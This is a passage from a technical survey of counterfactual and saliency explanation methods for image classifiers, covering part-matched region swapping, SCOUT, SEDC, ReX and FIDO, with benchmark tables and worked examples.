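Comparing the cells with the classifier's own features matched the parts in only 10.1% of cases. A bird classifier has learned to tell one species' beak from another's, whereas the part score has to treat them as the same part. The self-supervised network's features reached 22.0%, and a part detector trained on the true part labels reached 22.2%, so a better auxiliary network would add almost nothing on these birds. For medical images or other specialised material, Vandenhende and colleagues suggest that a different pre-training may be necessary.

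### Searching several distractors

Using several distractor images makes a turned head or a hidden wing in one of them matter less, but it also increases the number of possible swaps. With the 20 images that Zhang and colleagues use, each edit has 48,020 possible swaps instead of 2,401.

The part score helps here too, because it's cheap. It takes about 2,000 multiply-add operations per pair of cells, against 120 million for one run of the classifier's back part, and it doesn't change from one edit to the next. The full method works like this:

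1. Run the query and all distractors through the classifier's front part and through the auxiliary network, and keep both sets of features.
2. Compute the part score for every pair of a query cell and a distractor cell.
3. Keep the 10% of pairs with the highest part scores.
4. Run the back part on these pairs only, and make the swap with the best combined score.
5. Repeat step 4 until the class changes.

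A filter that is too tight can lose counterfactuals. Zhang and colleagues found all 4,407 counterfactuals with a similarity threshold of 0.2, but lost 261 of them with a threshold of 0.1.

With several distractors, the new cells may come from three or four different birds. The user then no longer has a single pair of photographs to compare, and the edited grid is even less likely to match any real image.

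### What the keypoint measures count

To test whether the parts match, Vandenhende and colleagues use photographs in which people have marked keypoints, single points at the centre of parts such as the beak, crown or wing. The near-keypoint measure is the share of edits whose cells contain a keypoint, a proxy for whether the search picks informative places. The same-keypoint measure is the share of edits in which the query cell and the distractor cell contain the same keypoint. The third measure is the number of edits needed to change the class.

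The same-keypoint figures look low even for good explanations, partly because a wing can stretch over two cells while its keypoint lies in one, so a swap that uses the other cell counts as a miss. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often the parts match. They also depend on whether they cover only the first edit or all edits up to the flip. On birds with VGG-16, the original search scores 17.2% on the first edit and 8.3% over all edits.

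### Where the improvement comes from

On the bird photographs with VGG-16, the full method raised the same-keypoint figure from 8.3% to 35.3% and lowered the number of edits from 5.5 to 3.9. By adding one component at a time, Vandenhende and colleagues show where these gains come from:

| Version of the search | Same keypoint | Near keypoint | Edits | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one distractor | 8.3% | 54.6% | 5.5 | 0.81 |
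| With part score | 22.0% | 52.1% | 6.8 | 1.02 |
| With several distractors | 13.8% | 65.6% | 3.5 | 9.98 |
| With both | 36.0% | 69.2% | 3.8 | 10.82 |
| With both, testing only the best 10% of pairs | 35.3% | 68.5% | 3.9 | 1.15 |

The part score alone lengthens explanations from 5.5 edits to 6.8, because it excludes swaps that would have moved the prediction further toward the other class. All of the saving in edits comes from the extra distractors. With several distractors, the part score adds only 0.3 edits, presumably because one of the birds usually shows the right part clearly. Together, the two changes add 27.7 percentage points to the same-keypoint figure, more than the sum of the 13.7 and 5.5 points they add separately.

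The paper's abstract calls the method "an order of magnitude faster" than a competing method. This is true compared with an unfiltered search through several distractors, which takes about 10 seconds, but the method is about 40% slower than the original search with one distractor. A stricter filter that kept 5% of the pairs cut the time to 0.64 seconds and still gave 4.2 edits and a same-keypoint figure of 34.9%.

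The gains vary between collections. Each cell in the next table gives the result for the original search, then for the full method, over all edits. The iNaturalist bird collection is larger and has more cluttered scenes. Hired annotators marked the keypoints on 2,060 of its images.

| Images | Network | Same keypoint | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | VGG-16 | 8.3% → 35.3% | 5.5 → 3.9 |
| CUB birds | ResNet-50 | 6.8% → 30.2% | 3.6 → 3.2 |
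| iNaturalist birds | VGG-16 | 11.5% → 36.9% | 5.5 → 4.3 |
| iNaturalist birds | ResNet-50 | 10.4% → 32.1% | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Dogs | VGG-16 | 3.7% → 16.4% | 6.3 → 6.6 |
| Dogs | ResNet-50 | 3.6% → 16.7% | 4.3 → 4.8 |

On dogs, explanations became slightly longer with both networks. Vandenhende and colleagues don't discuss this exception and write that their method does better on all measures and datasets. Perhaps the extra distractors save too few edits on dogs to offset the part score's effect on length. Dog parts also match only half as often as bird parts, so the bird figures may not hold for other kinds of images.

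The published failures involve odd-looking birds and photographs in which the distinguishing part is outside the frame. No choice of distractor can help with such photographs, because the query has no matching cell to replace.

Zhang and colleagues have since reported small further gains from adding object outlines and a ranking of query cells to the method. On birds with ResNet-50, the number of edits fell from 3.2 to 2.8 and the same-keypoint figure rose from 30.2% to 31.4%. But they made the outlines by prompting the segmentation model with the dataset's own keypoints, so the method used some of the information that the keypoint measures test. Most users won't have such annotations.

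### SCOUT: combining heat maps instead of searching

SCOUT, the method of Wang and Vasconcelos, also marks a region in each of two photographs but makes no swaps. It starts from attribution maps, which are saliency maps over the cells of the feature grid. A cell's value is the dot product of its features with the gradient of some output with respect to those features. For the query image, SCOUT multiplies three such maps:

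$$d = a(h_{c}) \cdot \bar{a}(h_{c'}) \cdot a(s)$$

The first map is high where the image supports the predicted class $c$. The second is the map for the other class $c'$, inverted by subtracting each value from the map's maximum, so it is high where the image gives little support to $c'$. The third shows where in the image the classifier's confidence $s$ comes from. In the simplest version, $s$ is the largest class probability. Wang and Vasconcelos add this third map because the maps of two similar species both tend to cover the whole bird, and the confidence map is usually much sharper.

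Suppose a cardinal's breast scores 0.9 for cardinal, 0.8 for summer tanager and 0.5 for confidence, while its face scores 0.6, 0.1 and 0.9. If 0.8 is the maximum of the tanager map, the breast gets 0.9 × 0 × 0.5 = 0 and the face gets 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.38. An ordinary saliency map would rank the breast first. SCOUT then repeats this for the tanager photograph with the classes swapped, and thresholds each map to get a region.

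SCOUT needs a few gradient computations and no search, so it handled 26.5 images per second with VGG-16 and 78.5 with ResNet-50. But it infers the regions from gradients and never runs edited features through the classifier. It therefore doesn't test whether swapping the regions would flip the prediction, and it yields no edit count or flip rate.

The formula also doesn't require the two regions to show the same part. They often do when two species differ in the colour of one part, because that part then stands out in both photographs. Wang and Vasconcelos measured the match by dividing the number of parts the two regions share by the number that appear in either. For single-cell regions and similar species, SCOUT scored 0.14 and the original search 0.09 with VGG-16, but both scored 0.15 with ResNet-50. In the rerun by Vandenhende and colleagues, on birds with ResNet-50, SCOUT's two regions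 contained the same keypoint 4.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for the first edit of the original search and 36.1% for their own method.

### Do matched parts teach better?

Vandenhende and colleagues compared all three methods in a teaching study on 155 pairs of bird species. Paid raters saw the labels "class A" and "class B" because names such as "red-headed woodpecker" would give the answer away. For each pair, a rater first saw ten test images and could answer "don't know", which every rater did. The rater then saw ten training pairs that showed only the regions marked by one of the methods, and classified the test images without the "don't know" option. To keep the comparison fair, every method used the same images and a single distractor, and raters saw only the first edit. The study therefore tests the part score without several distractors.

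| Method behind the regions | Random image pairs | Pairs chosen for part consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 80.5% | 82.1% |
| Original search | 76.7% | 64.3% |
| SCOUT | 77.4% | 62.8% |

On the random pairs, which show what a user can expect, the advantage is 3 to 4 percentage points. The paper gives no margin of error. If each pair of species produced ten answers per method, each figure rests on 1,550 answers, and the standard error of a difference is about 1.5 points. The actual error is larger, since answers from the same rater aren't independent. So the advantage is probably real but small. SCOUT's 77.4% is far below the 95% that Wang and Vasconcelos reported from their own test, which used a single pair of species.

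For the second column, Vandenhende and colleagues picked image pairs on which their method matched parts better than the other two, which they acknowledge exaggerates the difference. The gap of 18 to 19 points therefore doesn't estimate how much better their method teaches, because the pairs were selected for the other methods' failures. Their own method gained only 1.6 points from this selection, while the others lost 12 to 15.

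The column does help with the narrower question of whether mismatched parts harm learning, and they seem to. Raters did well on the same images when the regions matched, so the images weren't simply harder. Still, nobody assigned matched and mismatched regions at random, and the methods' regions may differ in other ways on these images, such as in how clearly they show the bird.

Matching parts also makes it possible to put an explanation into words. Vandenhende and colleagues trained simple classifiers for 77 attributes, such as "striped wing", and used them to name the attribute that contributed most to a swap. The named attribute distinguished the two species in 74.5% of cases, compared with 67.0% for swaps from the original search and 46.7% for SCOUT's regions.

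### Can a part constraint hide what the classifier does?

A classifier may rely on the wing for one species and the head for another. A method that favors swapping wings for wings could then make the classifier look more sensible than it is. Vandenhende and colleagues reply that the auxiliary network only influences which swaps the search selects. The classifier alone determines whether the edited features belong to the new class, whatever the weight $\lambda$.

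Every counterfactual that the method returns is true of the classifier's back part. But many counterfactuals are true of it, and the part score determines which ones the user sees.

How much it matters to match parts depends on how the classifier combines its cells. Suppose it simply adds up their contributions, and that in the query the wing contributes −4 and the head −3 to the new class's score, while the distractor's head would contribute 3 and its wing 2. The original search first replaces the wing with the head (a gain of 7) and then the head with the wing (a gain of 5). Swapping wing for wing and head for head gains 6 each time and ends with the same total of 12. The original search pairs a wing with a head only because they are the strongest evidence against and for the new class, not because this classifier compares wings with heads. Matching the parts therefore makes the explanation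 easier to read without hiding anything about how this classifier works.

Matching parts can take more swaps when the evidence for the two classes lies in different parts of the object. If only the query's wing counts against the new class (−4) and only the distractor's head counts for it (+3), replacing the wing with the head gains 7 in one swap, while matched explanations need two swaps to gain as much. The matched explanation is still correct, but it makes the classifier seem to need more evidence than it does. If the query photograph doesn't show the head at all, a matched explanation may leave out the head's role altogether.

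Such cases seem to occur. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* gives an example in which a classifier mistakes a cactus wren for a roadrunner. The head region leads to the wrong answer, while the region around the feet is decisive for the right one. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that the regions that matter most for two classes often differ. They tried ranking the distractor's cells by importance as well as the query's, so that a swap had to involve cells important to both classes and similar to each other. This reduced the number of counterfactuals from 4,407 to 3,577.

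A user can check for this by running the search twice on the same images, with $\lambda$ at 0.4 (matched) and at 0 (unmatched). If both runs need about the same number of edits, matching loses little. If the unmatched run needs far fewer and keeps pairing the same unlike parts across many images, the user should report that pattern as a finding about the classifier. It is better to start with the unmatched run for debugging and with the matched run for teaching people to recognise birds.

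### Swapping regions in a vision transformer

Region swapping still seems to be untested on vision transformers. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* leaves that test to future work. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches, represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and lets all tokens exchange information in every layer. Several recent experiments copy tokens between images for other purposes, and they suggest where a region-swapping search might work.

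The main risk is that a token stops describing its own patch. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes that transformers don't guarantee spatial coherence and that some layers retain little or none. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from a transformer trained to count objects. One image contains objects A and B, and the other only A. Copying A's token from a middle layer of the first image's run into the second's changes the count from 1 to 2, although A is present in both images. By that layer, A's token evidently contains information about the whole scene, so a box drawn around A as the region that changed the answer would mislead the user. In the early layers, the tokens still hold mostly local information that affects the prediction.

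Larger models show a similar pattern. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026) tests three vision-language models, which take images and text together, on pairs of images that differ in one edited region. Copying that region's tokens from one image to the other moved the model's verdict substantially in early layers, though usually not all the way. The effect faded with depth and came close to zero before the last token began to determine the verdict, at layer 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 18 in InternVL3-8B and 26 in Gemma-3-12B. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) also swaps visual tokens layer by layer, but swaps all of them at once. This helps locate the layers that process vision but can't single out a region.

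*Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) edits features without a distractor. It finds directions in a network's feature space that stand for concepts, and uses them to remove one concept from a patch and add another. In a street scene, replacing "road" with "building" changed the prediction to an apartment building with 22% confidence, and replacing "building" with "airplane" changed it to a runway with 57% confidence. Removing the old concept without adding a new one didn't change the predicted class in either case.

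Anyone who tries region swapping on a transformer should therefore cut the network early and test the cut first. One test is to copy a patch that looks the same in both images, like object A above. If that changes the prediction, the cut is too late for the boxes to be meaningful. An early cut leaves more layers to run for every swap, and a transformer with 14 by 14 patches has 38,416 possible swaps per edit for a single distractor. Keeping the best 10% by part score would reduce that number to about 3,800, if the auxiliary network's features line up with the patches.

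## Finding the smallest removable region with queries alone

SEDC, the segment-removal method of Vermeire and Martens, also works on classifiers whose internals are closed to the user, where region swapping can't run.

### Removing segments until the class changes

An image has far too many pixels to test in combination, so the first step is to divide it into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) describes a common algorithm for this, *SLIC*, which represents each pixel by five numbers, three for colour and two for position. SLIC spreads a chosen number of centres evenly over the image, assigns each pixel to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps. Vermeire and Martens preferred another algorithm, quick shift, because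 on a photograph of a chihuahua it put the nose, the tongue and each ear in separate segments. To remove a segment, they blurred it.

The search then works like this:

1. Remove each segment on its own and query the classifier. If any removal changes the class, go to step 5.
2. Otherwise, look at all the sets tested so far that the search hasn't yet expanded, and take the one whose removal lowered the score of the original class most.
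3. Add each of the other segments to this set in turn, and query the classifier on every enlarged set.
4. If none of them changes the class, go back to step 2.
5. If several sets changed the class in the last round, return the one that lowered the original class's score most.

This is a best-first search, so it can go back to a smaller set if the larger ones turn out badly. The published pseudo-code also has a misleadingly named "pruning step", which doesn't remove superfluous segments from the result. It only deletes a set from the list after expanding it, so that the loop doesn't expand it again.

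In an image with $l$ segments, finding a region of $k$ segments takes the search at least $kl - k(k-1)/2$ queries. The chihuahua photograph had 37 segments, and blurring two of them near the nose changed the prediction to "French bulldog". Finding those two takes at least 73 queries, and finding a region of five would take at least 175. Testing every set of up to five segments would take 510,415 queries.

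SEDC-T, the variant with a target class, ranks sets by the target's score minus the original class's score, and stops only when the target becomes the predicted class. The choice of target can change the explanation a lot. In a photograph classified as "military uniform", plain SEDC blurred the name tag, medal ribbons, bow tie and neck, and the prediction became "mask". With "bow tie" as the target, SEDC-T removed the ribbons and a button but left the bow tie.

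### A smallest set and a set that can't be reduced

Suppose an image has three segments, A, B and C, and the classifier has only two classes. The table gives the old class's lead, meaning its score minus the other class's score, after each removal. A negative lead means the class has changed.

| Removed | Lead of the old class |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| A | 0.20 |
| B | 0.25 |
| C | 0.35 |
| A and B | 0.05 |
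| A and C | 0.10 |
| B and C | −0.05 |
| A, B and C | −0.20 |

No single removal changes the class, so the search expands A, which lowered the lead most. It tests AB and AC, but neither removal changes the class. AB is now the best set, so the search adds C. This changes the class, and the search returns all three segments. Removing B and C would have been enough, but the search never tested that pair.

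A pruning pass after the search fixes this. It puts each segment back in turn and leaves it in the image if the class stays changed. With A back and only B and C removed, the lead is −0.05, so A stays in the image. Putting back B or C as well restores the old class, so the pass ends with BC removed.

The set BC is irreducible, because removing only part of it doesn't change the class. It is also a smallest set, because no set with fewer segments changes the class when removed. An irreducible set isn't always a smallest one. If removing A, B and C together changed the class but removing only some of them didn't, ABC would be irreducible, yet removing just two other segments, D and E, might also change the class. A pruning pass that starts from ABC can't find DE, because it only tries subsets of ABC.

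Vermeire and Martens define their explanation as irreducible, but for a neural network the search does not guarantee that the result is irreducible or smallest. David Martens and Foster Provost had proved irreducibility only for linear models. The search tests each segment on its own first, so a result with one or two segments is always a smallest set for that segmentation and fill. A result with three or more segments may contain superfluous ones. "Smallest" refers to the number of segments, and two large segments can cover more of the image than three small ones.

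In their 2020 preprint, Vermeire and Martens found a smaller set inside the result for only 2 of 100 cat photographs. In the published 2022 version, which tested 1,000 images from 20 classes, 195 results could be reduced, by 39% on average. Vermeire and Martens still consider the check optional because it can take a long time. For one result with 13 segments, testing all 8,177 remaining subsets took almost 8 minutes. But a pass that puts back one segment at a time needs only 13 queries, which is worthwhile when about one result in five is too large.

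A pruning pass is sure to reach an irreducible set only if the classifier is monotonic, meaning that once the visible part of an image gives the original class, showing more never changes it. Image classifiers are not monotonic. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a small part of a ladybug photograph that a ResNet50 classifies as a ladybug. With 10 more pixels of the photograph (20 according to another passage), the network classifies it as a newt, although it classifies the whole photograph correctly. After a pruning pass, it is therefore safer to say that no single segment can be restored without bringing back the original class than to say that the set is irreducible.

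### How SEDC compares with importance rankings

Vermeire and Martens compared SEDC with three methods that rank segments by importance. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the image, SHAP estimates Shapley values, and occlusion removes each segment in turn and measures the drop in score. The test used 200 ImageNet photographs and MobileNet V2, a small network from 2018, on a laptop. Each method ran ten times per image. The ranking methods don't determine how many segments to show, so Vermeire and Martens used the number SEDC had found.

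| Method | Segments shared by all ten runs | Mean time per image | Removal changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEDC | 100% | 6.57 s | 100% |
| LIME | 61% | 27.38 s | 29% |
| SHAP | 53% | 33.45 s | 45% |
| Occlusion | 100% | 1.85 s | 36% |

The last column favours SEDC, the only one of the four methods that searches for a class change. Still, it shows that the top of an importance ranking is a poor substitute for a counterfactual. When the explanation had more than one segment, occlusion changed the class in only 16% of cases, because it measures each segment with all the others still in place. SEDC scores 100% for stability only because it has no random component, so repeating the search on the same image gives the same answer, though other answers may be just as good.

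Vermeire and Martens gave SEDC-T a harder test, using 2,121 misclassified photographs with the correct class as the target and a limit of 15 seconds per image. The search reached the target for 86% of them. Some results pointed to a plausible cause of the error. For example, the network may have classified a beacon as a missile because clouds in the photograph looked like an exhaust plume.

A longer search would not necessarily have fixed many of the failures. In 36 of 57 photographs of a computer mouse that the network had labelled "desk", the search didn't reach "mouse", and both objects were in the picture. In another photograph, the network labelled the image "fly" even after every segment except the mouse had been removed. Removing segments can only take evidence away, so it can't reach a class for which the image contains too little. Vermeire and Martens suggest using the unfinished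 set of segments as a partial explanation, since it had narrowed the gap to the target class in 289 of the 290 failures. The set still isn't a counterfactual, so it should count as a failure in the flip rate.

There seems to be no later benchmark of SEDC on larger networks or on vision transformers.

### Ranking regions by responsibility

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) use the theory of actual causality, which defines what it means for one particular event to cause another. Their tool, ReX, was formerly called DeepCover, according to *You Only Explain Once* (2023). They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the classifier to give its original answer when a fixed value masks all the others. A set is minimal if no smaller subset of it is enough. A pixel's responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest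 explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation does.

ReX therefore looks for a sufficient region, while SEDC looks for what Kelly and Chockler call a necessary one. In the example with three segments, B alone is sufficient, because removing A and C leaves a lead of 0.10. C alone is also sufficient, with a lead of 0.05, but A alone is not. So B and C each have a responsibility of 1 and A has 0, even though removing A lowered the lead most. Changing the class requires removing both B and C. In general, if the classifier is monotonic, a removable region must overlap every sufficient region.

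Finding exact explanations is intractable. Chockler and colleagues prove that even checking whether a given set is one is co-NP-complete, so ReX approximates:

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles.
2. Show the classifier each combination of rectangles with the rest masked. There are 14 to test, leaving out the empty one and the whole image.
3. Give each rectangle a responsibility based on the combinations that keep the class.
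4. Cut up the rectangles in the smallest such combination in the same way, and continue until they contain fewer than 10 pixels or all four have equal responsibility.
5. Repeat this from 20 random starting partitions and average the results into a map.
6. Starting from a fully masked image, add pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

For step 3, the published description of the algorithm doesn't quite match the definition. It counts how many other parts one has to mask before masking a given part changes the class, which would give B and C a responsibility of 1/2 instead of 1. The final region isn't necessarily irreducible, because step 6 never removes pixels added earlier. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025), which uses ReX to compare networks, therefore calls its output approximately minimal.

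The number of queries is at most on the order of $2^s n N$, where $s$ is the number of parts per cut (4), $n$ the number of pixels and $N$ the number of starting partitions (20). This gives a very pessimistic bound of about 16 million for a 224 by 224 image. If every cut reduces the area by a factor of four, the rectangles fall below 10 pixels after seven rounds, so 20 partitions take about 2,000 queries. Step 6 can require well over a thousand more if it adds one pixel at a time. SEDC probably needed between 100 and 250 queries per image in the benchmark, judging by how fast the same laptop ran LIME and the subset test. An advantage of ReX is that its published search uses only the name of the winning class and no scores.

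The latest results come from the journal version of June 2026. Chockler and colleagues applied step 6 to the rankings of other methods as well, and measured how much of the image each one needed to restore the class. These are the averages on ImageNet:

| Network | ReX | LIME | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.3% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 2.9% | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Vision transformer | 16.9% | 22.5% | 62.8% |

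ReX needed about 6 seconds per image on an Nvidia A40 graphics card. The average sizes of 3% to 5% given in the paper's summary hold only for the two convolutional networks. On the vision transformer, the averages for the four image collections were between 14% and 22%, and Chockler and colleagues don't explain the difference. ReX also doesn't do best on every measure, although their discussion implies that it does. On the transformer, for instance, LIME's ranking raised the classifier's confidence faster as pixels were restored.

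A small sufficient region isn't always convincing. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with 0.60 confidence. The sufficient region kept the label with a confidence of only 0.04, which can be the highest score among a thousand classes. They therefore extend ReX to find "complete" regions, which keep the class when shown alone and change it when removed. The complete region for the washbasin had a confidence of about 0.76, and removing it changed the label to "toilet seat". *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* tests both kinds of region on medical images and notes that complete regions are generally larger and contain more information.

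### When several regions are equally good

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, measured how often an image has more than one minimal sufficient region. They divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and looked for sets of patches that kept at least 90% of VGGNet's original confidence and contained no smaller set that did. Their beam search extends up to 15 sets in parallel, so it can find several such sets for one image. The search needs gradients as well as queries, because it takes its starting patches from a gradient-based saliency map.

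For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough, which is a fifth of the image. The paper's figures are inconsistent on how many images had several separate regions. It gives an average of 1.87 regions with no shared patches, and 2 as the most common number. But in another table, 79% of images had only one such region, 15% had two and 3% had three or four, which implies an average of about 1.2. It is safer to conclude that at least a sixth of the images had several, or at least 31% if two regions may share one patch. The search can miss regions, so the true percentages may be higher.

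*Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) extracts several regions from one ReX map. In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of a tennis player "racket". Two of the sufficient regions overlapped the racket, with a confidence of about 0.23, and a third showed part of the player's shorts, with a confidence of 0.25. A user who saw only one of the first two would have concluded that the network relied on the racket.

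They criticise the 90% threshold of Shitole and colleagues as too permissive, because a region can pass without its class being the top prediction. This can happen when the original confidence is low, but for a confident prediction the threshold is much stricter than ReX's own criterion, which accepted the washbasin at 0.04. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) still uses the threshold, combining it and the beam search with SLIC superpixels to collect as many minimal regions per image as possible.

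People seem to benefit from seeing the alternatives. Shitole and colleagues arranged three regions in a graph that also showed how the confidence fell when single patches were missing. They asked 60 students which of two partly covered images the network would score higher. Students with the graph got 8.6 of 10 questions right, while students with either of two saliency maps got 5.3 and 5.4, hardly better than guessing. Another group, who saw the regions without the rest of the graph, scored significantly lower than those with the full graph, so part of the benefit came from seeing what each patch contributes.

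A user who has found one minimal region should therefore describe it as "a region that is sufficient" or "a region whose removal changes the class", not as the region the classifier used. The user should also report how many regions the search found, what they have in common, the class and confidence for each, and how many queries the search was allowed. The published SEDC method keeps only one of the sets that changed the class in the last round, so the user should first keep them all. To find others, the user can run the search again for each segment in the result, with that segment locked in place. In the three-segment example, no removal changes the class while either B or C is locked, so BC is the only minimal removable set. If a rerun reaches its query limit without finding another set, one may still exist.

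### Settings and signs of trouble

Vermeire and Martens chose their segmentation and fill by eye, largely from the chihuahua photograph, so their settings are a starting point that hasn't been shown to be optimal. The fill can also change the result. For the same warplane image, the new class was "wing" in the preprint and "hummingbird" in the published version. ReX doesn't depend on a segmentation, but a single random partition gives a crude map, so ReX averages over 20 partitions.

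| Choice | Sign that it is wrong | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | A returned segment contains both object and background, or another algorithm points to a different part | Compare two algorithms; on scans without clear colour boundaries, use ReX |
| Number of segments | Too few: the result covers most of the object. Too many: single removals all lower the score by nearly the same tiny amount, and results run to a dozen segments or more | Start with about 40 and halve or double the number |
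| Stopping rule | The new class leads by a hair, or a sufficient region keeps its class with very low confidence | Require a minimum lead or confidence before stopping |
| Query budget | Many searches end without a class change, or ReX gives a different region with another random seed | Raise the limit or the number of partitions, and count unfinished searches as failures |

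## Building a saliency map with a generative fill

SEDC and ReX test one region after another. A search with access to the classifier's gradients can instead adjust the mask over the whole image at once. Two 2017 papers developed such searches with simple fills like blur. A year later, FIDO replaced the simple fill with an inpainter.

### The deletion question and the support question

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, describe two "games". The deletion game looks for the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse. The preservation game looks for the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. With $x$ for the query image, $\hat{x}$ for the fill and $m$ for a mask with values between 0 and 1, the masked image is

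$$\Phi(x, m) = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \hat{x}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If $f_c$ is the probability of class $c$, the two games are:

$$\text{deletion:}\quad \min_m\ \lambda \|1 - m\|_1 + f_c(\Phi(x, m))$$

$$\text{preservation:}\quad \min_m\ \lambda \|m\|_1 - f_c(\Phi(x, m))$$

The term $\|1-m\|_1$ measures how much of the image the mask removes, and $\|m\|_1$ measures how much it keeps. The weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty per pixel.

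In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) define almost the same regions and call them the smallest destroying region and the smallest sufficient region. Chang and colleagues and *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) use the terms deletion region and supporting region. Dabkowski and Gal show a photograph of several seals in which the supporting region contains parts of one seal's face, and the classifier is still more than 90% confident. The deletion region is much larger.

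Fong and Vedaldi solve the deletion game with 300 steps of gradient descent, usually with a strong blur as the fill. Without further constraints, the search finds masks that exploit flaws in the network. One mask had swirls along the rim of a cup, and another had sharp marks in the sky but left the pole it should have removed. Fong and Vedaldi therefore learn a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it. They also penalise differences between neighbouring mask values (the total variation) and shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so that the mask can't depend on exact pixel positions. A higher mask value means more blur in the paper's blur formula but less grey or noise in its other two formulas, which matters when implementing the method.

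A user can test such a map by editing the photograph. For an image labelled "chocolate sauce", the map highlighted a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi blurred each by hand and found that the spoon did matter more, perhaps because the training photographs of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, a competing saliency method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

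Dabkowski and Gal look for one mask that answers both questions. If $p_{\text{alone}}$ is the class probability when the classifier sees only the marked region, and $p_{\text{rest}}$ the probability when it sees everything else, their loss for ImageNet has four terms:

$$-\log p_{\text{alone}} + w_1\, p_{\text{rest}}^{0.3} + w_2\, \text{AV}(m) + w_3\, \text{TV}(m)$$

TV is the total variation, AV is the average mask value, and $w_1$ to $w_3$ are weights. The first term rewards a region that supports the class on its own, and the second penalises any class probability that remains after the region is removed. Because of the exponent, a remaining probability of 0.01 still counts as 0.25, so the search keeps reducing it.

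Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network to produce the mask in a single pass, instead of solving for it separately for each image. It handles more than a hundred images per second, but each classifier needs its own masking network, which they trained on 250,000 images. At first, the network always marked the dominant object, whatever class it was supposed to explain. They fixed this by giving it a wrong class 30% of the time and penalising any mask it then produced. A useful check on a trained masking network is to request a map for a class that isn't in the photograph, which should be empty.

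By 2020, there were so many variants of these searches that Phang, Park and Geras (2020) studied them together under one general formulation.

### How FIDO averages over fills

Blur and grey give the classifier images unlike any it saw in training, so its response to them may say little about how it handles real photographs. Chang and colleagues define the score of an incomplete image as an average over plausible completions. If $r$ is the removed region and $x_{\setminus r}$ the rest of the image, then

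$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}, x_r)\bigr]$$

Suppose the region covers a bird's head, and the classifier gives the species probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 for three equally plausible fills. Its probability for the species without the head is the average, 0.6. Nobody knows the true distribution of completions, so FIDO takes its fills from an inpainter.

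In practice, the method only roughly approximates the average in the formula. The main inpainter, CA-GAN, is a generative adversarial network, trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its images from real ones. It returns one completed image for each image and mask, so most of the variety seems to come from different masks rather than different fills for the same hole. Chang and colleagues also tried a variational autoencoder as the inpainter, and got better results from its average prediction than from random samples.

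An inpainter has to know which pixels are missing, and a mask value of 0.4 doesn't settle that. FIDO therefore gives each pixel $u$ a keep probability $\theta_u$ and draws masks $z$ of zeros and ones, as if tossing a separate weighted coin for each pixel:

$$q_\theta(z) = \prod_u \theta_u^{z_u} (1 - \theta_u)^{1 - z_u}$$

The search changes the keep probabilities rather than a mask, so it doesn't have to test every possible mask. Even a grid of 56 by 56 cells has about $10^{944}$ possible masks.

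Coin tosses have no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the probability usually leaves the result the same. The Concrete relaxation replaces each toss with a smooth function of the probability and a random number $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde{z}_u = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{t}\left[\log\frac{\theta_u}{1-\theta_u} + \log\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right]\right)$$

Here $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and $t$ is a temperature. For a keep probability of 0.7 and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the bracket is 0.44. At a temperature of 1, the mask value would be 0.61, which neither keeps nor removes the pixel. At FIDO's temperature of 0.1, it is 0.99. At the same temperature, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ gives a mask value of 0.07, so the pixel is almost entirely removed. The gradients are slightly biased because the mask values are only nearly zero or one.

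The full procedure, with the settings that Chang, Goldenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Adaptive Dropout and Generative In-filling*, an early version of the FIDO paper, give for their experiments, is:

1. Set every keep probability in a 56 by 56 grid to 0.5 and enlarge the grid to the size of the image by interpolation.
2. Draw a batch of masks with the Concrete relaxation at a temperature of 0.1.
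3. For each mask, let the inpainter fill in the removed pixels from the kept ones.
4. Run the classifier on the completed images, and average the log-odds and the size penalty over the batch.
5. Pass the gradient back to the keep probabilities and update them with Adam, a common form of gradient descent. The learning rate starts at 0.05 and falls linearly.
6. After 300 batches, read the keep probabilities as the saliency map.

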